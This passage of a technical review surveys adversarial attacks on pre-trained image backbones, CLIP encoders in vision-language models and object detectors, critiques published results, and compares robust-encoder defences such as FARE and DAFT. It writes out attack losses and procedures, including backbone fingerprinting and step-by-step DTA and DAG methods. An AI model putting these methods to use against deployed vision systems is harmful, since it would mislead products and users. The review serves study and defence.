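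The main tests used three downloaded backbones, each fine-tuned on ten tasks, including cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers. Two were a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, trained with SimCLRv2 to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. The third was a vision transformer, trained with MAE to fill in hidden parts of images. With the noise version of the attack, error rates on the whole test set averaged 77.8% for ResNet-50, 72.2% for ResNet-101 and 95.3% for the transformer.

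In one experiment on STL10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, a fine-tuned model correctly classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked ones after five passes through the training data. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.0% on clean images but fallen to 29.0% on attacked ones. Fine-tuning for longer, which moves the model further from the public weights, therefore doesn't necessarily protect the user.

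Three problems affect the published figures:

- The researchers saved the perturbation after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 steps and reported the best result. An attacker who can't test on the victim can't make that choice.
- For the two-layer version on ResNet-101, the paper prints an average of 67.1%, but the ten results average 71.9%. The version with noise, at 72.2%, is therefore hardly better.
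- The column headings for the transformer are probably wrong. The table gives an error rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10, although a model that gave the same answer to every image would be wrong only 90% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues later ran the same attack on an MAE transformer at a slightly smaller budget and got an error rate of 90.0% on CIFAR-10. When each paper's ten results are sorted by size, the two lists agree to within four points, so the values are probably right. The average doesn't depend on the headings.

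Ban and Dong attribute the attack's success to gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradients from two different images. When alignment is high, the same change works on most images, so a perturbation computed on ImageNet should also work on photographs of cars. Their basic attack has an alignment of 0.61, compared with 0.002 for the original universal perturbation. They also report that alignment correlates with success on fine-tuned models, but without their own attack, the correlation across the other seven in their table is slightly negative. The momentum version has the lowest alignment of all and the highest success of those seven.

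### Pushing the backbone's output away

An attacker may not know which images the backbone was trained on. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assume only that the attacker has the backbone and some unrelated images. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator, a network that turns one fixed random input into one universal perturbation. The generator's loss is

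L = L_adv + 5·L_hfc + L_q.

- L_adv falls when the backbone's output for the altered image becomes less like its output for the original, relative to its outputs for other images.
- L_hfc is −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖, where x′ is the altered image and H is a filter that keeps only fine detail. It rewards changes to texture, on which neural networks rely heavily.
- L_q is ‖x′ − x‖, which keeps the change small.

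AdvEncoder's generator can make a perturbation of up to 10/255 or a visible patch covering 3% of the image. Unlike the first-layer attack, AdvEncoder targets the backbone's final output, so it also depends on the later layers. That should make it more sensitive to full fine-tuning, but in the main tests the user seems to have trained only a linear head.

Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 backbones from 14 pre-training methods. They shrank all images to 64 × 64 pixels and tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, STL10, traffic signs and 100 ImageNet classes. When the backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet and the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images, the success rate on STL10 was 45–68% with an adversarial perturbation and 82–92% with an adversarial patch.

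The paper doesn't make clear which images this success rate counts. It can't easily be the error rate over all images, because an older attack called NAG scored 9.0% against a model that misclassified 34.9% of images with no attack. If the rate covers only images that the model first got right, accuracy can be estimated. For the backbone trained with a method called Barlow Twins, clean accuracy on STL10 was 65.1%:

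- The perturbation's success rate was 55.5%, which leaves 65.1% × 0.445 = 29.0%.
- The patch's success rate was 82.4%, which leaves 65.1% × 0.176 = 11.5%.

The results for image retrieval, the task of finding pictures similar to a given one, don't have this problem. With the same backbone, a standard measure of the quality of the top ten results fell from 81.0% to 23.3% under the perturbation and to 21.2% under the patch.

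AdvEncoder also had higher success rates than the first-layer attack on six backbones, at 53–62% compared with 31–54% for the version with noise. However, the attacker in this comparison used CIFAR-10 images against backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, while Ban and Dong designed the first-layer attack for someone who has the pre-training data. A real attacker would often have ImageNet, since it is public.

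### Finding the vulnerable layer

The first layer isn't always the best one to attack. Zheng and colleagues studied three 12-layer vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. The most vulnerable layers were 1–3 in MAE, 7–9 in DINO and 11–12 in AugReg. DINO learns without labels by comparing different views of an image, and AugReg learns from labelled images. The team designed an attack that finds the vulnerable layers using only the public backbone.

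A vision transformer's layer produces a list of vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to patches of the image. If f_k(x)_t is token t at layer k, the loss is the average cosine similarity between the original tokens and the altered ones:

S_k(x, x′) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(f_k(x)_t, f_k(x′)_t),

where |T| is the number of tokens. A similarity of 1 means that a token still points in the same direction, and 0 means that its new direction is at right angles to the old one. The attacker lowers S_k in the same way as in projected gradient descent, with a budget of 10/255. (The published update rule has a plus sign, which would raise the similarity. An attacker has to subtract the step.) The attack then proceeds as follows:

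1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the similarity falls below 0.25, use the result.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack layers 4 to 12 together. Find the four layers with the lowest similarity.
3. Start from the original image once more and attack those four layers for 20 steps.

This attack computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs the image in advance but not the user's labels or weights.

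The researchers used the same ten tasks as Ban and Dong and trained models with full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a correction built from two 768 × 8 matrices has only 12,288. AdaptFormer also freezes the original weights, and adds small trainable modules beside some of the layers.

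The table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks, calculated from the paper's results. PAP is the universal first-layer attack, and DTA is the Downstream Transfer Attack.

| Backbone | User's training | No attack | PAP | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Full fine-tuning | 82.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| MAE | LoRA | 86.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| MAE | AdaptFormer | 85.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| DINO | Full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 77.0% | 11.9% |
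| DINO | LoRA | 86.9% | 51.4% | 5.7% |
| DINO | AdaptFormer | 84.7% | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| AugReg | Full fine-tuning | 86.6% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| AugReg | LoRA | 84.2% | 54.4% | 4.2% |
| AugReg | AdaptFormer | 81.9% | 52.2% | 4.9% |

PAP nearly eliminates accuracy on MAE, the only transformer in Ban and Dong's main tests, but lowers the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned DINO model by only 11 points. Their 95.3% result is therefore a poor guide to vision transformers in general. DTA works on all three backbones, but it has the advantage of fitting a separate perturbation to each image. The researchers also tuned every attack's settings and reported the best result.

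The fully fine-tuned DINO model on CIFAR-10 shows how to read the original figures. The paper gives a clean accuracy of 98.77% and a DTA success rate of 74.82%, where success means any error on the test set. For the 10,000 test images:

- Before the attack, the model is right on 9,877 images and wrong on 123.
- Under attack, it is wrong on 7,482 and right on 2,518, so its accuracy is 25.18%.
- If all 123 original mistakes remain, 7,359 errors are new. That is 74.5% of the images the model first got right.

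The original mistakes hardly matter here, but they do on harder tasks. Without an attack, the fully fine-tuned MAE model classifies only 48.2% of aircraft images correctly. DTA's reported success rate on that task is 99.1%, and more than half of this could come from images the model misclassifies anyway.

Larger backbones may be harder to attack. Across four tasks, DTA caused an average error rate of 93.1% on a small AugReg transformer and 75.3% on a large one. The results for the middle-sized model are less reliable, because its PAP figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for DINO.

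### Choosing the wrong answer

All the attacks since 2022 described so far are untargeted. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, try to control the answer by choosing a "threat image" x_t and copying its features. They train a generator G that gives each image its own perturbation, with the loss

2‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂, where x′ = x + G(x).

The first term brings the backbone's final output for the altered image close to its output for the threat image, and the second keeps the change to the image small. If the two outputs are close enough, the user's head gives both images the same label.

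The 2018 attack on transfer learning already matched the features of a target image, although the paper that introduced the generator describes its own attack as the first targeted one on pre-trained encoders. The generator adds speed, because once trained it can produce a perturbation for a new image in a single pass.

The attacker also has limited control over the predicted label. If the threat image shows a dog and the user's model sorts leaves by disease, the model will give the altered leaf the same disease label it gives the dog, and the attacker can't know which label that is without querying the model.

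Lei and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with ten different methods. In the main tests, the user trained only the head. The table shows the averages when the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 images.

| User's task | Images given the threat image's label | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| STL10 | 93.4% | 14.9% |
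| Photographs of ten kinds of animal | 60.8% | 22.5% |

A ten-class model that gives every image the same answer is still right about 10% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 result means the attack controlled the model completely. The averages combine backbones with very different results. On the animal photographs, success ranged from 21.2% for a backbone trained with MoCo v3 to 98.3% for one trained with SupCon. The paper shows accuracy without an attack only in a chart.

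When the researchers replaced their distance measure with InfoNCE, the kind of loss that AdvEncoder uses, the targeted success rate fell to between 9.5% and 12.0%. On these datasets, a model gives about a tenth of ordinary images the chosen label anyway, so the attack had in effect stopped working.

A universal perturbation, optimised once for all images, was also much less reliable than the generator. Its average success rates on the three tasks were 34.9%, 76.1% and 9.1%, while the generator's were all above 99.9%. Making every image look like the same target to the backbone seems to require a different change for each image.

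### Which training method leaves the user more exposed

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned with LoRA or AdaptFormer are more vulnerable to these attacks than fully fine-tuned models, because the original weights stay frozen and the features change less. Their results support this more clearly for weak attacks than for strong ones.

Under PAP, the DINO models lose 11.3 points of accuracy after full fine-tuning, 35.5 after LoRA and 41.4 after AdaptFormer. The AugReg models lose 21.0, 29.8 and 29.7 points respectively. The pattern is similar on a backbone pre-trained to resist attacks, where the error rate is almost 10 points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, although clean accuracy is about the same.

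Under DTA, the difference mostly disappears. All the MAE models keep about 5% accuracy, and the AugReg models do slightly worse after full fine-tuning than after the other two methods. Only DINO fits the conclusion, and more than nine-tenths of its gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from two of the ten tasks, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On house numbers, the gap is very large:

| User's training, DINO backbone | No attack | DTA |
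|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.3% | 62.9% |
| LoRA | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| AdaptFormer | 96.3% | 9.7% |

House numbers look quite unlike most ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have changed the backbone more for this task than for the others. The paper doesn't test that explanation.

Training only the head should leave the user most exposed, but direct evidence for this is limited. Zheng and colleagues didn't test head-only training. Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder still works well after full fine-tuning, but they tested this on only one pre-training method.

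Lei and colleagues provide a better comparison, on STL10. Full fine-tuning made almost no difference for five of six backbones, and targeted success stayed above 97%. For the sixth, trained with ReSSL, targeted success fell from 98.9% to 70.7% when the attacker had CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that a pre-trained backbone's weights barely change during fine-tuning. The test omits four of the ten original backbones, including the three on which the attack had been least successful with a frozen backbone. Fine-tuning might have protected users of those backbones more.

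Across these results, full fine-tuning sometimes helps and rarely hurts much, but it isn't a dependable defence. Even with full fine-tuning, DTA left average accuracy below 12% on every backbone. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes a fine-tuning method for this problem, Gen-AF, and tests it against attacks including PAP and AdvEncoder.

### Does the attacker know the backbone?

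All four recent attacks assume that the attacker knows which backbone the user fine-tuned. This is often realistic for a model on a public registry, since its listing may name the backbone, but a private service does not have to disclose it.

Bolun Wang and colleagues described a way to identify which public backbone a service uses. For each candidate backbone, the attacker makes an image whose output features are all close to zero. A linear head computes w·v + b for each class, where v is the list of features, so if v is zero, only the offsets b remain. A service built on that backbone will tend to return unusually even probabilities for the image. The test works only if the service returns probabilities, and it is less reliable if the service's developer has retrained the backbone.

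Universal perturbations offer a simpler method, which doesn't require the attacker to know for certain which backbone the service uses. The attacker can prepare one perturbation for each of 20 popular backbones, add each to a separate copy of an image, and submit all the copies. If one perturbation changes the label, the attacker can try it on other images.

The attack may work even if the target model was fine-tuned from a different backbone. Lei and colleagues trained their generator on one backbone and used it against eight others. Average success against those eight was 80.6% when they trained it on SimCLR and 56.4% when they trained it on SwAV. The published averages differ because they also include the training backbone. Individual results ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%, so an attacker can't count on success. The conditions were also favourable, because all the backbones had the same architecture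 and pre-training images.

### Would people notice the changes?

The budgets in these tests are larger than the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues allow 10/255, as do Zhou and colleagues, and Ban and Dong allow 0.05, or 12.75/255. The accuracy figures above therefore don't show what would happen at 4/255, where all these attacks should do less damage.

Lei and colleagues clip their perturbations to a budget but don't give its value. They note that raising the weight on the feature-matching term from 2 to 5 made the changes noticeable. AdvEncoder's patch is visible by design. In a 64 × 64 image, a patch covering 3% of the area is about 123 pixels, or roughly an 11 × 11 square in the corner.

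The main experiments didn't include human viewers, so it remains untested whether a person would notice a change of 10/255. That probably depends on the picture, since a faint pattern is easier to see against a clear sky than on grass. Visibility also matters only if someone checks the images. A service that automatically sorts thousands of uploads may have no one checking them, and an attacker could then use a visible patch.

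## Attacks on image encoders inside vision-language models

Many vision-language models, which answer text prompts about images, use a CLIP-family image encoder trained by another team. An attacker can download the same encoder and disrupt the features it produces. Attacks on fine-tuned classifiers work the same way, except that the features go to a small head instead of a language model. Surveys also count attempts to make vision-language models produce forbidden text as adversarial attacks.

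### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For image j in a batch, the training loss is

−log [exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ)],

where sⱼₖ is the similarity between image j and text k, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss falls as the image becomes more similar to its own text than to the others. A second term does the same for each text.

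To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". As Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust CLIP*, the model chooses the class k with the highest value of

cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)),

where tₖ is the text for that class. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user doesn't train the model on examples of the classes.

Suppose the image's features are (3, 4), and the text features are (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog". The cosines are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", so the model predicts "cat". If an attacker changes the pixels until the image's features are (4, 3), the prediction becomes "dog". A user who fine-tunes a classifier can keep its head private, but here the class texts serve as the head, and an attacker can often guess them.

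### From the encoder to the language model

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes two ways of connecting an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder with its original weights. A small trained projection layer converts the encoder's features into vectors like those that represent words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses a larger encoder and adds cross-attention layers, which let the language model use the image features at several depths. Meta also updated the encoder's weights during training, so an attacker would need Meta's version.

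In both designs, the language model receives only features, so it can't check them against the original pixels. If several products use the same encoder, an image that corrupts its features can cause errors in all of them.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, which share a CLIP encoder but have different language models. They used one model to create adversarial photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and then gave these to the other model. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100.

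| Images | OpenFlamingo's captions | LLaVA's captions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| Attacked through OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| Attacked through LLaVA | 8.3 | 3.1 |

Adversarial images made with OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score by 78%. When the researchers replaced LLaVA's encoder with ones trained to resist attacks, the same images did little harm. This supports the idea that the encoder is the shared weak point, but the test doesn't show how an ordinary encoder from another family would have done.

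Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that attackers could reach closed models in the same way, but they tested only open ones. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues in which transferred adversarial images succeeded against Google's Bard 22% of the time, Bing Chat 26%, GPT-4V 45% and ERNIE Bot 86%. Newer models have replaced these systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current closed models resist such attacks.

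### Pushing an image away from its caption

An attacker who knows a correct caption t for an image can look for a perturbation that solves

minimise cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

If both feature vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Lowering the cosine from 0.8 to 0 raises the squared distance from 0.4 to 2. To lower the cosine, the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD) and subtracts each step.

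*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Sibo Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of the loss, in which the attacker increases the distance between the attacked image's features and any chosen reference. The attacker can use the original image's features as the reference and then doesn't need a caption.

An attacker can target zero-shot classification with the ordinary classification loss, using the image-text cosine similarities as class scores. Schlarmann and colleagues did this on 13 datasets, and CLIP's average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, half of what RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

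An attacker with access to the whole vision-language model can also trace the gradient of the language model's loss back through the encoder to the pixels, then change them to raise the loss on the correct answer. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 attack steps against each of several correct answers, then used more precise arithmetic in a second attack on the images that had resisted the first. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 4.0. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 2.9%, and to 0.0% with changes of up to 4/255.

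The number of steps can change the success rate a lot. In another test at 2/255, the researchers tried to make LLaVA caption a photograph with a false sentence they had chosen. They succeeded in all 150 attempts with 10,000 steps, but in only 59.3% with 500.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision under PGD

Fox and colleagues found much smaller losses in accuracy in December 2025. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 13B and Llama 3.2 Vision using PGD with full access to the weights, and tested the models on 500 VQAv2 questions. The table gives accuracy at five of their six budgets.

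| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama's largest drop in accuracy was 10.4 points, at a budget of 4/255. In the 255/255 run, its accuracy fell 10.2 points from 41.6% without an attack, while LLaVA's fell 36.0 points. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in their tests, particularly at the larger budgets.

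That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, Llama lost 15% of its original accuracy and LLaVA lost 8%. At 8/255, the losses were 23% and 10%. Llama lost a smaller share than LLaVA only at 128/255 and 255/255, and a budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any other image.

Llama's low starting accuracy is also a problem, because a model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompt format, image preparation or generation settings caused most of the difference.

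The attack was probably weak. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so a strong attack should do at least as much damage at the larger budget. Instead, Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. The researchers used only five steps at 2/255 and 30 at 255/255. Their loss formula includes the image and question but not the correct answer, so it's unclear how directly the attack worked against that answer.

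They also scored answers leniently, accepting any answer that contained a correct one or was contained in it, so "no" would count as correct when the answer was "snow". This may be why LLaVA scored 87.4%, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured 75.5% for the 13B model on the same dataset.

The 7B version of LLaVA, which uses the same type of CLIP encoder, kept only 2.9% accuracy at 2/255 in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues and 7.7% in tests by Sibo Wang and colleagues. The larger language model probably doesn't explain the gap, since Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger language model didn't improve robustness. The strength of the attacks is a better explanation, so LLaVA's seven-point loss is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do. The results also don't show that Llama's cross-attention layers or larger training set protected it, which Fox and colleagues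 tentatively suggest.

### One perturbation for many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a universal perturbation that would work on CLIP encoders the attacker had never used. They computed it on many public encoders by solving

minimise the average of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255,

where fᵢ is one of the surrogate encoders and the average covers images and encoders. The loss compares features only within one encoder, so the encoders can have different architectures and produce lists of different lengths.

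Using every encoder at every step would be slow, so the attack picks the few with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ).

Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's loss, which is high if the perturbation doesn't yet fool that encoder. The second term is larger for encoders that the attack has rarely picked. Here nᵢ is the number of times it has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks. After 100 picks, the second term is 1.52 for an encoder picked four times and 0.61 for one picked 25 times.

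Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on nine encoders that weren't among the surrogates, using eight classification datasets. They define success as the share of the original score that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% accuracy to 20% counts as 75%. Average success was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64. The best earlier method reached 51.6%, and AdvCLIP, an earlier attack on pre-trained encoders, reached 3.1%.

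The paper attributes the attack's success mainly to Rᵢ, which favours encoders that the perturbation doesn't yet fool, and reports that the exact formula for choosing among them matters less. But its results suggest that having a pool of encoders matters more than Rᵢ or the formula, since picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points less than the full rule.

The same perturbation also lowered the scores of complete vision-language models. The table shows what share of its score each model lost to the 64-encoder version on COCO captions and two question-answering datasets.

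| Model | COCO captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 3B | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA 7B | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

None of these models' encoders was among the surrogates, so an attacker can do some damage without knowing which encoder a product uses. Knowing it probably helps a great deal. LLaVA kept about 70% of its caption score under this attack at 12/255, but only 22% at 4/255 when Schlarmann and colleagues used perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo, which shares its encoder. Their attack also fitted a separate perturbation to each image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing an encoder.

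An attacker may not need to compute anything, because Huang and colleagues have published a collection of ready-made perturbations.

### Training the encoder to resist

A developer can replace a vulnerable encoder with one that has learned from adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training damages CLIP because it breaks the match between images and texts, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to preserve the match. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder on

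minimise over φ: the sum over images of max −log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)))],

where z is any image within the budget of the original and t_y is the text for its correct class. PGD finds the most damaging z, and training then makes its features match the correct text better.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its training uses only the texts for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort features that matter for other classes. It also depends only on the cosine between image and text features, which ignores their length. The image features (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, but LLaVA's projection would produce different outputs for them.

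Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. For each image, it minimises

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the features that the original encoder gave the clean one. If it succeeds, LLaVA can use it without any retraining. The researchers also prove that small changes in the features cause only small changes in the cosines. If an image's original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1.

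Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA with two steps of PGD at 1/255, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with ten steps at larger budgets for a fairer comparison. The table gives their results with and without an attack at 4/255. The zero-shot column shows the average over 13 datasets, and the other two columns show results for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, clean / attacked | COCO caption score, clean / attacked | VQAv2 accuracy, clean / attacked |
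|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% / 0.0% | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% / 27.0% | 98.4 / 30.3 | 66.9% / 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% / 20.5% | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% / 31.9% | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% / 32.4% | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage is that it loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA. When trained at 4/255, FARE lowers clean zero-shot accuracy by 12.0 points and TeCoA by 18.9, while both restore about the same amount of accuracy under attack. FARE's half-point lead under attack comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scored 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one, which is what a model would score by giving nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the average accuracy under attack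 is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

Clean accuracy also falls much more on some datasets than it does on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. Developers should therefore test a robust encoder on the kind of images they will use before adopting it.

A robust encoder can become a shared target. Adversarial images computed on ordinary CLIP barely affected LLaVA when it used a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and it scored about 115 on captions. Attacking LLaVA with that encoder in place lowered the score to 31.0. The FARE encoders are public too, so an attacker who knows a product uses one can compute new images on it.

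### Adding captions to the training

Sibo Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas in dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT). One part of the loss is FARE's distance from the original features, with a weight of 0.5. The other part uses full captions instead of class names:

max(cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁻)) − cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁺)) + 0.2, 0),

where t⁺ is the correct caption and t⁻ is the most similar wrong caption in the batch. If the cosines are 0.30 for the correct caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, this loss is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the correct caption leads by 0.2.

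They trained all the methods on COCO at 4/255 and tested them on 11 classification, two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The table gives average scores with and without an attack at 4/255, again using LLaVA-1.5 7B for captions and questions.

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, clean / attacked | Caption score, clean / attacked | Question-answering accuracy, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
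| Original CLIP | 76.4% / 0.0% | 102.4 / 3.1 | 55.3% / 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% / 16.5% | 64.7 / 20.9 | 43.0% / 21.3% |
| FARE | 58.3% / 21.6% | 82.7 / 30.6 | 48.1% / 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% / 23.0% | 80.8 / 32.7 | 47.5% / 24.5% |

DAFT restores slightly more performance than FARE under attack, but it also lowers performance slightly more when there is no attack. Its lead in question answering is 0.9 points. With 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, the standard error of each average is about 0.7 points, so chance could account for much of that lead.

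Training every method on COCO makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which available encoder is best. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet. On the same 11 classification datasets, their version trained at 4/255 averages 62.6% without an attack, 45.9% at 2/255 and 31.0% at 4/255, compared with 57.4%, 38.9% and 23.0% for DAFT. Both teams used the same type of encoder and similar attacks, so the older FARE encoder looks like the better choice for zero-shot classification. With LLaVA, DAFT scores higher under attack on COCO and VQAv2, while the older FARE scores higher on Flickr30k and TextVQA, though the two teams' attacks on LLaVA differed somewhat.

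Sibo Wang and colleagues used COCO partly because they lacked the computing resources for a larger set of captions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, a method that trains on images and texts from the web and keeps the encoder's features and predictions close to those of the original encoder.

These defences work best against the kind of change used in training. Huang and colleagues report that adversarially trained encoders still fail against ℓ2 perturbations and visible patches. The defences also require access to the encoder's weights, so customers who use a closed model through a web service can't apply them.

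## Attacks on detectors and segmenters, and attacks in the physical world

Vision systems in cars and security cameras have to locate objects as well as identify them, so they use object detectors or semantic segmenters. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, while a segmenter gives every pixel a class, such as road or pedestrian. Developers usually build both on a pre-trained backbone. Attackers often can't edit the images these systems receive, so they have to change something in front of the camera.

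### Measuring boxes and pixel labels

Both tasks are scored by overlap. If A is the predicted region and B the true one, their intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a detector draws a 100 × 100 box 20 pixels to the right of the true one, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A box commonly counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

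For a segmenter, A is the set of pixels the network assigns to a class, and B is the set that really belongs to it. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average over all classes.

Detectors need a measure that also penalises false alarms. For each class, the boxes are ranked by confidence, and

AP = (1/G) Σ P(k),

where G is the number of real objects, the sum covers the correct boxes, and P(k) is the share of the top k boxes that are correct. Suppose an image set contains two dogs, and a detector's three "dog" boxes are correct, wrong and correct, in that order. The average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 83%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes. Some benchmarks smooth the precision values first, which changes the result slightly.

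### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treat both tasks as many classifications of the same image. Each pixel is a target for a segmenter, and each proposed box is a target for a detector. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), gives every target tₙ a randomly chosen wrong label l′ₙ and lowers

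L = Σₙ [f(x, tₙ)ₗₙ − f(x, tₙ)ₗ′ₙ],

where lₙ is the correct label and f gives the raw class scores. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the targets that the network still labels correctly.
2. Compute the gradient of L for those targets only.
3. Scale the step so that its largest change is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and apply it.
4. Repeat until no target is labelled correctly, or for at most 200 rounds against a segmenter and 150 against a detector.

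Detectors are harder to attack because changing the image can also change which regions they classify. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies them, so on the altered image it may propose new regions that the attack never covered. Xie and colleagues therefore kept about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of 300, so that any new region would lie close to one they had already attacked.

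| Public network | Measure | No attack | DAG | Same perturbation, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex, segmenter | mIoU | 48.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% |
| FCN-VGG, segmenter | mIoU | 65.5% | 4.1% | 65.5% |
| FR-ZF-07, Faster R-CNN detector | mAP | 58.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |
| FR-VGG-07, Faster R-CNN detector | mAP | 69.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% |

Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation made it almost harmless.

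Unlike projected gradient descent, DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, so these results are hard to compare with those at 4/255 or 8/255. The attack on FCN-VGG took 54 rounds on average, so a pixel value could in principle change by up to 27/255. Most changed far less, and the root-mean-square change per pixel, taken over all three colour channels together, was about 0.7/255.

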